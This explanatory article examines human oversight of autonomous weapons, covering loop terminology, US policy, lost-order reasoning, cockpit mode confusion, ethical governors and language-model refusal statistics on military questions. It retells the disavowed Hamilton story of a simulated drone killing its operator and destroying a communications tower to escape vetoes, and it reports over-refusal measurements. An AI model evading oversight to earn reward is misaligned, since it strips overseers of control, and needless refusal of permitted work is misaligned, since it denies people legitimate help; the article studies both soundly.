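# Human oversight of lethal autonomous systems when operators cannot tell what the machine will do

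## Who watches an autonomous weapon, and what they can do

An autonomous weapon can, once someone has activated it, select and attack targets without further human action. The definition depends on function, so such a weapon may be a gun on a ship's deck, a missile or a small drone, and its software need not involve artificial intelligence. Typically, sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a predefined target profile, according to an October 2026 explainer in Outlook India that follows the International Committee of the Red Cross. Armed forces have used automatic air defences, which respond to incoming missiles and aircraft faster than a person could, for more than twenty years. *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, cites an estimate that 89 countries have them.

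Human oversight is what people do about an autonomous weapon while it operates. Most of it falls to operators. An operator is anyone a military assigns to direct or supervise a weapon system, whatever their power to intervene. An autonomous weapon by definition selects its own targets, so its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where. The Turkish news outlet Anews pointed this out in November 2026, just after governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to work on rules.

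### From order to strike

An attack by an autonomous weapon has six steps after the commander's order: activation, search, target classification, decision to attack, release and impact. How much of this a control room can follow depends on the link, the radio or data connection that carries video and status to the operator and commands to the machine. Militaries publish little about their control screens, so the table describes what a drone with a camera and a working two-way link could plausibly offer an operator, rather than any particular product.

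| Step | What happens | What the control room may see | What it may send back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | People set the area, the time limit and the target profile, then arm and launch the weapon | Self-test results, position on a map, battery or fuel | Changed settings, recall |
| Search | The weapon flies its pattern and its sensors sweep the ground | Live video, flight path, strength of the link | A new search area, recall |
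| Classification | Software compares an object with the target profile | A box drawn round the object, a label, perhaps a confidence score | Confirmation or correction, if the design allows it |
| Decision to attack | A person approves the attack, or a rule in the software commits the weapon to it | A request for approval, or a notice that an attack is starting | Approval or veto |
| Release | A missile leaves its rail, a gun fires, or a drone starts its dive | A changed status line, a picture that closes in on the target | An abort command, if the weapon has one and can still receive it |
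| Impact | The warhead explodes | A dead screen, or smoke on the camera of another aircraft | Nothing that affects this strike |

Operators have most of their influence by the end of activation. By then, people have decided what counts as a target and where the weapon may look for one, and with some weapons they make no further choices. Designs differ most in how they handle the decision to attack. The same box on a screen can be a request for approval in one system and a notice that the weapon is about to attack in another.

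Radio links limit what operators can see and do. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology explains that military radio often has little bandwidth, while high-resolution images need a lot. An enemy can also detect or block the transmissions. Engineers can move more of the processing on board so that the machine transmits less, but it then has to behave as expected while nobody monitors it. Operators may therefore see less of a weapon that copes well with jamming.

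The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets requirements for the operator's interface. It must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they will perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not mention acknowledgement of an individual order, though a generous reading of "system status" could cover it.

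### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort these weapons by the person's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve an attack. With a human on the loop, the machine may attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine attacks and no one can approve or stop the attack.

The phrases are convenient and have no settled legal standing. They also mislead people who ought to know better. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said that a lethal effect against another human required a human in the decision-making process, and he thought this well within current policy. No such requirement existed, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington think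 tank, which adds that "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The 2023 revision of the directive did not add it. (The writers of US targeting doctrine do use the phrase, and according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, they now foresee AI that starts actions while humans monitor.)

The Department of Defense directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A new Ukrainian interceptor drone fits this description. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry said that the operator picks out the incoming attack drone and gives the command to engage, and that the interceptor can then guide itself to the target. This operator would be described as "in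 the loop".

Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The British Brimstone missile seems to meet that definition in one of its uses, because crews can program it in advance to search a set area and to identify, track and strike vehicles there. The British briefing describes this capability but does not call it autonomous, so the classification is an inference from the American wording.

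An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement, including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording sets the deadline at unacceptable damage, so some damage may occur before operators step in. The standard example is Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, when it runs in a mode that lets it engage incoming missiles by itself. This kind of supervision corresponds to a human on the loop.

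The two sets of terms do not match exactly. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though nobody may be able to call it back after launch. The Department also counts missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the selected targets in view when it switches on. So the category depends partly on how people use the weapon. An area-searching missile could be semi-autonomous if the crew fires it at a column of tanks they have just watched enter a valley. The same missile would be autonomous if they fired it into the valley on the general expectation that tanks pass through, because the Department treats a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a type of tank. Given such fine distinctions, it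 is unsurprising that Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### How one weapon changes category

An operator can move a weapon from one category to another by changing its mode. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the US Department of Defense's original 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that Aegis and the US Army's Patriot air defence system both have modes with varying levels of autonomy. The Department now treats any weapon with an autonomous mode as an autonomous weapon when reviewing it, even if crews seldom use that mode. That makes sense for approving a design, but it does not help someone who needs to know which mode was on at a given moment. Many reported uses of lethal autonomous weapons remain in dispute partly because outsiders cannot establish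 the mode.

A broken link can also move the human from on the loop to out of it, without anyone touching a switch. If a supervised weapon defends a base from which its operator is a hundred kilometres away, and it keeps engaging after jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer intervene, even though the hardware, software and official label are unchanged. The 2012 directive left less room for this, because it let supervised weapons skip senior review only where they sat alongside people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. As Scharre points out, the 2023 text drops that condition, and the Department can now, without special approval, put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel, where the operator can stop it only through the link.

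Under the directive, a weapon must end an engagement or obtain further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the link is down, it can only end the engagement. But the rule applies when the weapon is unable to stay within its limits, and the weapon's own software has to detect that. If the sensors have locked on to the wrong truck inside the right area and before the deadline, the software may not detect a problem.

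When a weapon loses its link to the operator, it does what it was programmed to do. It may return home, continue to the target already selected, circle and wait, or search for something that matches the target profile. Only the last behavior turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. A drone can navigate by its own camera through heavy jamming and still need a person to select and approve what it attacks.

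A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, human operators steered the drone towards the station, and the drone then used AI to select a specific target there, apparently propane tanks. Investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, and software that appeared to select targets visually. The account is based on the wreckage and on Ukrainian and expert judgement, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the account is right, the machine chose what to hit after people had chosen the place, so neither "in the loop" nor "out of the loop" describes the whole flight.

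### What "oversight" runs together

A yes-or-no answer to whether a human oversees a weapon can be useless, because "oversight" covers four abilities and an operator may have any combination of them.

*Seeing* means having access to the weapon's current location, camera feed and reported state. *Understanding* means knowing why the weapon is acting as it is, for example which features of a vehicle made it match the target profile. *Deciding* means that the attack happens because this person chose it. *Stopping* means being able to prevent an attack that would otherwise go ahead.

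Deciding on a target, being able to stop the attack, and understanding it are often separate. A crew running Aegis in an automatic mode can see an engagement begin and can stop it without having decided on that target. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile has decided on the target but may have no way to stop the missile. An analyst who reads the data logs a month later may understand the attack better than anyone in the control room did, but can no longer stop it.

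The Department of Defense addresses seeing, understanding, deciding and stopping, but for different people and at different times. It asks for status feedback so that the operator can see what the system is doing. It also wants technologies that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers at a test range or the operator on shift. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgement hours earlier, when setting the search area. Its principles for military AI include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A military could satisfy all of this and still leave the person at the screen able only to watch. Even operators who can intervene may not do so, because people who watch a reliable machine tend to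 check it less than they should, a habit known as automation complacency.

### The two ways to go wrong

Oversight has to guard against both wrong attacks, in which the machine attacks when it should not, and missed attacks, in which it fails to attack when someone has properly ordered it to.

Most public argument concerns wrong attacks, for good reason, and so do most of the safeguards in the American directive. The directive's term is "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and includes unacceptable harm to bystanders. But the Department defines "failure" as any inability of a system to perform as intended, whether the cause is a coding error, jamming, a decoy or a misunderstanding between person and machine, so missed attacks count too. It also says that minimising failure does not mean reaching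 "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

Designers can reduce mistaken attacks by accepting more missed targets, or the reverse. If the software attacks only when an object's match with the target profile scores above some threshold, raising the threshold means the weapon will hit fewer school buses but let more missile launchers escape. At a high enough threshold, it never attacks. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but for any given sensor somebody has to choose the threshold, usually long before the operator's shift starts.

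When an autonomous weapon attacks something it should not have, operators in the control room see an explosion, and someone will have to account for it. When it fails to attack a target it should have, they may see only a weapon circling over a road, as they would shortly before an attack.

### An order without a reply

In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it and explodes, is circling above a road. A commander orders an attack on a particular vehicle, and the operator marks the vehicle on the screen and sends the attack command. The video continues to show the vehicle in the middle of the picture, the map shows the munition on its circuit, and the battery reading falls by one percentage point. The operator receives no acknowledgement, rejection or error message in response to the command.

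This is a semi-autonomous weapon by the American definitions, since an operator selected the vehicle. It remains one as long as the software confines it to that vehicle, which the operator cannot check from the video. She largely has the first of the four abilities. She has also made the decision, or passed on her commander's. She does not understand why nothing is happening. Even she cannot tell whether she can stop the attack, because video travels down from the munition and commands travel up to it, so a good picture shows only that the downward link works. A cancellation would have to travel up the same link as the order that has gone unanswered.

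If the munition never dives, the result is a missed attack, and the vehicle's crew goes on to do whatever the commander wanted to prevent. Suppose instead that a bus pulls in beside the vehicle a minute later. The order was proper when the operator sent it, but carrying it out now may result in a wrong attack, and she may be unable to cancel it.

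## Not knowing whether the machine will carry out the order

The operator with the circling munition knows what she ordered and can see the vehicle, but she does not know whether the weapon will attack it, and watching longer may not help her find out. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a paper about computers that exchange messages, Halpern and Moses (1990) define an agent as knowing a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. By this definition, she knows that the munition will dive only if it would dive in every situation that gives her the same video, map and silence. Several quite different situations would give her these, and in some of them the munition never dives.

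### Four causes behind one picture

The order may never have arrived. It may have arrived, but a condition for attack, such as a minimum height, has not yet been met. The munition may be in a different mode than the operator believes, perhaps one that tracks a marked vehicle without attacking it. Or the software may interpret the scene or the goal differently from the operator, for example by classifying the vehicle as an ambulance. In each case the vehicle stays in the middle of the picture and the munition keeps circling, but the sensible response differs.

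| Cause | Sensible response | Risk if she has guessed the wrong cause |
|---|---|---|
| The order never arrived | Send it again, perhaps through a relay aircraft | A weapon that already holds the order may count the repeat as a second one |
| A condition for attack does not hold | Wait, or move the weapon to where the condition holds | If the order never arrived, the target drives away while she waits |
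| The weapon is in another mode | Change the mode, then check the order | If the software has misread the scene, the change may release an attack on the wrong object |
| The software reads the scene or the goal differently | Cancel, look again and mark the target afresh | If a condition was about to hold, she has thrown away a proper attack |

Most operators would probably repeat the order, which helps only if the link lost it. The operator's screen would look the same if an AI model had declined the order. She may not have time to try each remedy in turn. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone that escaped human control for only three minutes caused a tugboat to capsize. A display of the munition's next planned action would help her tell some of these causes apart, if the link could transmit it.

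### Two generals and a messenger

The usual remedy for lost messages is an acknowledgement, which helps but cannot make both ends of an unreliable link certain of a joint plan. The standard demonstration is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may get lost or be captured.

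General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. A will not attack until he hears back, because the enemy may have caught the messenger. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, but he cannot tell whether it got through, and he knows A will not attack without it. So B waits for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A cannot tell whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge ("A knows that B knows") but does not establish the next.

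A cleverer exchange would not help, as can be proved by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If none is delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack cannot be guaranteed. Now suppose that some number of messages is too few but one more would be enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the scheme must ensure that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives. The smaller number would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the supposition. So no number is enough. This holds even on a night when every message gets through, because the generals cannot tell that night from one on which the last message was lost.

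The generals lack *common knowledge* of the attack, which would require that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. To gain it, each general would have to learn infinitely many new facts, according to *Common knowledge revisited*, a later restatement of the theorems.

The problem arises with a weapon when someone else's action depends on the strike. Suppose a platoon must cross the road at the moment the munition hits, neither may act without the other, and they can communicate only by radio. No exchange of messages can guarantee that they act together.

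Despite this result, a munition can still attack on a single order that arrives, whether or not anyone learns that it arrived. Coordination that nearly always works is also possible. Halpern and Moses point out that, under suitable assumptions about delivery, the generals can follow a scheme in which, if one attacks, the other will attack with high probability. If A sends ten messengers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through, and attacks at dawn regardless, the chance that B misses the news is one in ten billion, a risk real generals would accept.

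Message losses may not be independent, however, because an enemy who holds the only road can catch every messenger. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) models an adversary who chooses which messages get through and may block them all. The computers in that model can toss coins, and its probabilities come from those tosses once the adversary has fixed the inputs and the pattern of losses. Deliberate jamming is more like this adversary than like random loss, so a delivery rate measured on a test range without jamming may be a poor guide to the rate in battle.

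*A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the proof also assumes the generals start without a plan to attack. If, before launch, the platoon and the munition's crew agree to attack at 14:00, they need no further messages. But calling off the attack would take messages, and for the same reason, no exchange of messages could guarantee that they cancel together.

### What silence tells the operator

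An operator on an unreliable link has to reason with probabilities. In an invented example, an order reaches the munition with probability 0.9. The munition replies to every order it receives, and the reply gets back with probability 0.8. The operator sends an order and hears nothing.

Out of 1,000 such orders, 100 never arrive. The other 900 do, and the operator receives 720 replies, while 180 replies go missing. She therefore hears nothing in 280 cases, and in 180 of those the munition has the order:

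$$P(\text{order arrived} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.18}{0.28} \approx 0.64$$

So there is a 64% chance that the order stands, and an operator who takes silence to mean that it did not arrive will usually be wrong.

The chance that an unanswered order arrived depends heavily on how reliable the replies are. If 99% of replies got back, it would drop to about 8%. Replies usually come down the same path as the video, so a steady picture is some evidence that replies would get through, and therefore that an unanswered order never arrived. These figures are not the chance that the munition will attack, because an order that has arrived may still be waiting on a condition or a change of mode.

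If she sends the order again, there is a 58% chance (0.64 × 0.9) that both copies arrive, using the original numbers and assuming that losses are independent. With a single munition that explodes on impact, the extra copy has no effect. But a drone with several missiles may fire one for each copy, and a ground station may pass the second copy to the next munition in the queue. The second strike could then hit people who have come to help the survivors of the first. If she gets no reply to the second order either, there is a 41% chance that both copies arrived and a 13% chance that neither did.

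Numbering orders removes most of the danger that a resent order will cause a second attack. If every order has a serial number and the weapon keeps a record of the numbers it has received, it will reply to a second copy of order 17 but not attack again. The operator can then resend the order as often as she likes. But the protection fails if she retypes the order and it goes out as number 18, or if the repeat goes to a different munition with its own record.

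An expiry time deals with orders that stand for too long. Halpern and Moses prove that where delivery is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would become so without any communication at all. Their example of something that can is the time on a shared clock: at five o'clock, it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. An expiry time takes advantage of this. If the weapon may not begin an attack on order 17 after 14:05, then at 14:05, plus a margin for disagreement between the clocks, the operator knows that the order can no longer start an attack, whether or not it ever arrived. (A dive that began at 14:04 may still be under way.)

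A shared clock also helps when a link always delivers messages but the delay is uncertain. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after a fixed delay. Without a time stamp, each further layer of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another full delay, so the processors never reach common knowledge that a message was sent. If they share a clock and R2 includes the sending time in the message, they reach it after a single delay.

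A 45-second limit on starting the attack would probably have protected the passengers on the bus that pulls in after a minute. The operator would have had to set this limit in the original order, since she may be unable to add it once the link has failed. Short limits will also cause some proper orders to lapse while the weapon is still getting into position.

### Orders that arrive and do nothing

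An acknowledgement shows the operator that the order arrived, but not what the machine will do with it. Much of the evidence on this comes from airline cockpits, where pilots instruct the automation and then wait for the aircraft to respond. *Mode confusion* means being wrong about which mode a machine is in or what it does in that mode.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots each fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown this type of aircraft on scheduled routes, and the other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control. An observer set off faults, recorded what each pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments.

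One question was how to abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off thrust, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected, although three of them noticed the omission when asked about it directly. One of the four who disconnected it thought this was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

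Other errors were closer to the operator's problem. Eight pilots engaged the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, which the descent required, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start to descend. Seven pilots, five of them trainees, at least once entered new target values and forgot to engage a mode that would act on them. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand from the new target alone that he should go there.

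The observer also cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking directly at the instrument. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to indicate a fault. An operator who gets no reply to an attack order likewise has to notice that something is missing.

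These numbers do not show how often pilots make such mistakes on ordinary flights, because the sample was small, the researchers built the flight around known weak points, and the take-off result rests on what pilots said they would do. Still, the experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, so inexperience does not explain all the mistakes. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can also hear the engines and feel the aircraft move, which a weapon's operator cannot do.

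A machine can also change mode as a side effect of a valid instruction. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to a crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one he had set before. Within that range, the selection also switched the aircraft into "open descent", a mode that idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits already in the computer. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

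### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

Sarter and Woods cite a remark by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener that crews of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the machine is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. The second question concerns *understandability* and the third concerns *predictability*. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines both in military AI, which should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. When UNIDIR released the study, it complained in *Mystery Machines* (2020) of "significant ambiguity" about what the two words mean.

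Operators can understand how a weapon works without being able to predict what it will do, and the reverse is also possible. Engineers may be unable to explain why an image classifier picks out tanks, even though it has done so in thousands of trials. An operator may understand a simple rule ("attack any radar that transmits in this area") but be unable to predict the next attack because she does not know who will switch on a radar. The classifier is a concern when conditions differ from those in the trials. With the radar rule, the operator mainly needs better information about the area.

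Predictability also depends on how detailed a prediction the operator needs. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims that ten drones attacked soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, with AI identifying the targets. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that he said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If he is right, the result for the area was highly predictable, but his description doesn't show which person a particular drone would hit. An operator would need to predict that if a civilian walked into the field.

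Weapons that keep learning after deployment would be even harder to predict. Homeland Security News Wire contrasts them with static systems, which developers can test against known scenarios before deployment. A weapon that updates itself on battlefield data may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests, and an enemy can use camouflage or electronic warfare to corrupt what it learns. The commentary does not claim that the recent Ukrainian or Russian drones worked this way.

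Even after a strike, it may be hard to establish which cause was responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted on a jammed mission. Accounts of the Zaporizhzhia petrol station attack conflict. The New York Times, as summarised in Outlook India, reported that human operators steered the drone towards the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it flew with no link to an operator, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that it apparently had no antenna for one. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, people had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If that is correct, the software may have had the intended target and the airframe may have missed it. That problem would need a different fix from a recognition error.

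### Does the machine intend anything?

People often explain a machine's behaviour by what it is trying to do. An operator may say, for example, that the munition "wants a better angle". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it can be a useful shorthand for prediction. An operator who assumes that the munition's goal is to hit the vehicle from above can expect it to climb before it dives, without knowing anything about its code. Halpern and Moses similarly say that a processor "knows" something when its information rules out the alternatives, without making any claim about minds.

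The word also brings in assumptions that may be false. If an officer orders a soldier to destroy a truck and a bus pulls up, the officer can expect the soldier to see that the order now means something different. A munition may have only a score for how well the target matches the truck, and the bus does not change that score. An operator who assumes the munition will act on the intention behind her order will mispredict what it does when an accurate prediction matters most.

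There is also a legal objection. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires a human intention tied to a specific attack. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had selected a category of target rather than a particular victim. Even if the answer were the drone, no court could try it.

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz put intention at the centre of the debate in an essay of April 2026. In the Italian version, *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull'IA è un'illusione* ("Why it is an illusion to think that humans can intervene in an AI-based war"), Maoz (2026) starts from the premise that people do not fully understand the inner workings of AI. He describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before the trigger is pulled. On this view,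 the usual argument about humans in the loop is a comforting distraction, because a person can approve an attack without understanding what the system is about to do.

*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, agrees that militaries are pushing capable and poorly understood systems into war, but argues for measuring the systems' behavior rather than their intentions. It discusses a strike on a building beside a sports field that was visible in publicly available satellite imagery. Checking the target against that imagery might have raised the alarm, and would have required no theory of what any software intended.

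The reply's argument is stronger for the operator on shift. She can use a record of what the munition did in 500 trials with a bus nearby, whereas a claim about its intentions helps her only if it predicts something she can check. But measurements cover only the conditions that somebody thought to measure. In other conditions, the operator or the engineers need some explanation of why the weapon behaves as it does, and Maoz is right that they often lack one.

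In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his telling, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say. When the operator forbade some attacks, the drone lost the chance to earn those points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to forbid attacks.

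News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, told the news site Insider that the Air Force had run no such simulation and that Hamilton's remarks appeared to have been anecdotal and taken out of context. Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

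The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but it does show how describing a machine's intentions can help predict its actions. Trainers who tested only whether the drone still attacked its operator would have passed it after the penalty, while someone who said that it "wants points and treats the veto as an obstacle" might have foreseen the attack on the tower. That person could have made the same prediction without the word "wants", using the scoring rule and a list of the actions open to the drone.

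The story also depends on a design choice, because destroying the tower gains the drone points only if the drone may attack whenever no veto arrives. If it instead needed approval for each target, and its software enforced that rule, cutting the link would leave it with nothing it was allowed to attack.

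## Machines that may refuse a lethal order

A refusal occurs when a machine's software rejects an order that the machine has received and could carry out. The munition above the road, for example, might not dive even though it has received an attack order and every condition for an attack is met. To the operator, a refusal looks the same as a lost message.

### Refusals and what resembles them

A malfunction, an engineered safety limit or a supplier's withdrawal of service can also stop an order from being carried out. These causes differ from a refusal in who decided that there would be no attack, and in how much the operator can learn beforehand.

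| Why there is no attack | Who or what decided | Example | What the operator can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Nobody | A fin jams or a program crashes | A failure rate from tests |
| Engineered safety limit | Designers, who set a fixed physical condition | The warhead does not arm until the munition is a set distance from its launcher | The exact condition |
| Refusal | A check on whether the order is acceptable | The software rejects a strike on a vehicle that it has classified as an ambulance | The rules, if people wrote them; otherwise only a rate from tests |
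| Withdrawal of service | The supplier | A company ends a contract, or switches off a model that runs on its own servers | The terms of the contract |

A refusal can be a mistake. If a machine refuses to fire because its classifier mistook a white-roofed missile launcher for an ambulance, the classifier has failed, but the rule against striking ambulances has worked as written. Engineers would need to repair the classifier and leave the rule unchanged.

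### The ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that can refuse is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech described in 2009. Its purpose was to make war robots behave better than human soldiers, who may turn violent under the stress of combat. The governor is a separate module that checks what the weapon's targeting software proposes to do. Two later discussions, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) and *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), together give these steps:

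1. People load the rules: the law of war, and the rules of engagement for the particular operation. Some are prohibitions and others are obligations.
2. The targeting software proposes an attack.
3. The governor compares the proposal with the rules. It vetoes the attack if the attack would break any prohibition or leave any obligation unfulfilled.
4. If the proposal passes, the governor estimates the collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things near the target. It searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

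The governor must also ensure that any force is proportional, so presumably it withholds the attack if every combination would do too much harm.

Suppose the munition above the road had a governor with one prohibition (no attacks on medical vehicles) and one obligation (a commander must have named the target). The marked vehicle passes both tests. When the bus pulls in beside it, the estimate of collateral damage rises sharply. The munition has only one warhead, so the governor can change only the direction and timing of the dive. The best choice may be to wait until the bus leaves, which is probably what the commander would want. But unless the governor reports the delay, the operator cannot tell it from a veto or a broken link.

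The governor can apply the right rules only if it receives correct descriptions. If it receives the label "combatant" for a farmer, it will apply the rules for combatants to him. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* points out that fighters in many wars wear no uniform, which makes it very hard even for people to tell them from civilians.

*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) raises the opposite objection, that the governor may slow the weapon down and block many legitimate strikes because it only restrains attacks that other software has already proposed. This limitation is real, since such a filter can prevent wrong attacks but can never prevent missed ones, and may cause some. The paper also faults the governor for not learning, so that it depends on people to adjust it. For an operator, this is closer to an advantage, because she can know the rules in force only if they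 have not changed since launch.

A governor also examines individual actions or short plans. Ten strikes on one street might each pass a proportionality check but together destroy the street, and a governor that judged each strike separately would not detect this. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes adding a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

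### Refusals that come from training

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, instead learn to refuse. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer usually trains it further on examples of requests it should decline. The model then tends to decline similar requests, but no one can write that tendency out as a list of rules. Developers may also run separate filters that block requests before they reach the model or answers after the model produces them.

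The military writes the rules for a governor, and a commander can ask for them before an operation. A company's training shapes a language model's refusals, usually with civilian users in mind, and the commander can only ask how often the model has refused similar requests.

Armed forces mostly use these models to help people with intelligence and planning, so a refusal typically leaves an analyst without an answer. A refusal would stop a strike only if the order had to pass through the model to reach the weapon.

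### How often language models refuse

Refusal rates in published tests range from zero to 98%, largely because the testers asked very different things. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would commonly ask and models were likely to refuse.

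The researchers searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If they found one, another language model judged whether the reply was a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission of ignorance. Three other models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers tested those too. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Veterans' questions answered | Veterans' questions refused | Variations refused |
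|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 25.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 42.4% | 54.6% | 33.0% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% | 45.1% | 22.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | 39.2% | 45.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner AI | 3.0% | 96.7% | 77.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8% | 98.2% | 83.5% |

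Most of the remaining replies were evasive or blank. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave no reply to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, probably because a filter outside the model blocked the output.

The testers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for the military, so they have a commercial interest in high refusal rates for general-purpose models. They conclude that armed forces need models designed for military use from the ground up. They keep the veterans' questions private, although US military members and civil servants may ask to audit them. However, they also published an embarrassing result for their own EdgeRunner 20B, which is a military-tuned version of an OpenAI model and refused 97.0% of the same questions. So a military that buys a specialised model may still get the refusals of the model it was built on.

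In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found far fewer refusals. Working at Virginia Tech and partly funded by the US Office of Naval Research, they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. One question was about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, 1.7%, and most models refused none. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%, about a twentieth of its rate on the veterans' questions.

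The Virginia Tech team had checked its questions by hand to remove violence, so that words alone would not set off a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B still declined some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". Johns and colleagues say that refusals tend to concentrate in high-consequence situations, but they base this on 33 refusals in nearly 11,000 replies. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the 33 may be badly formatted answers.

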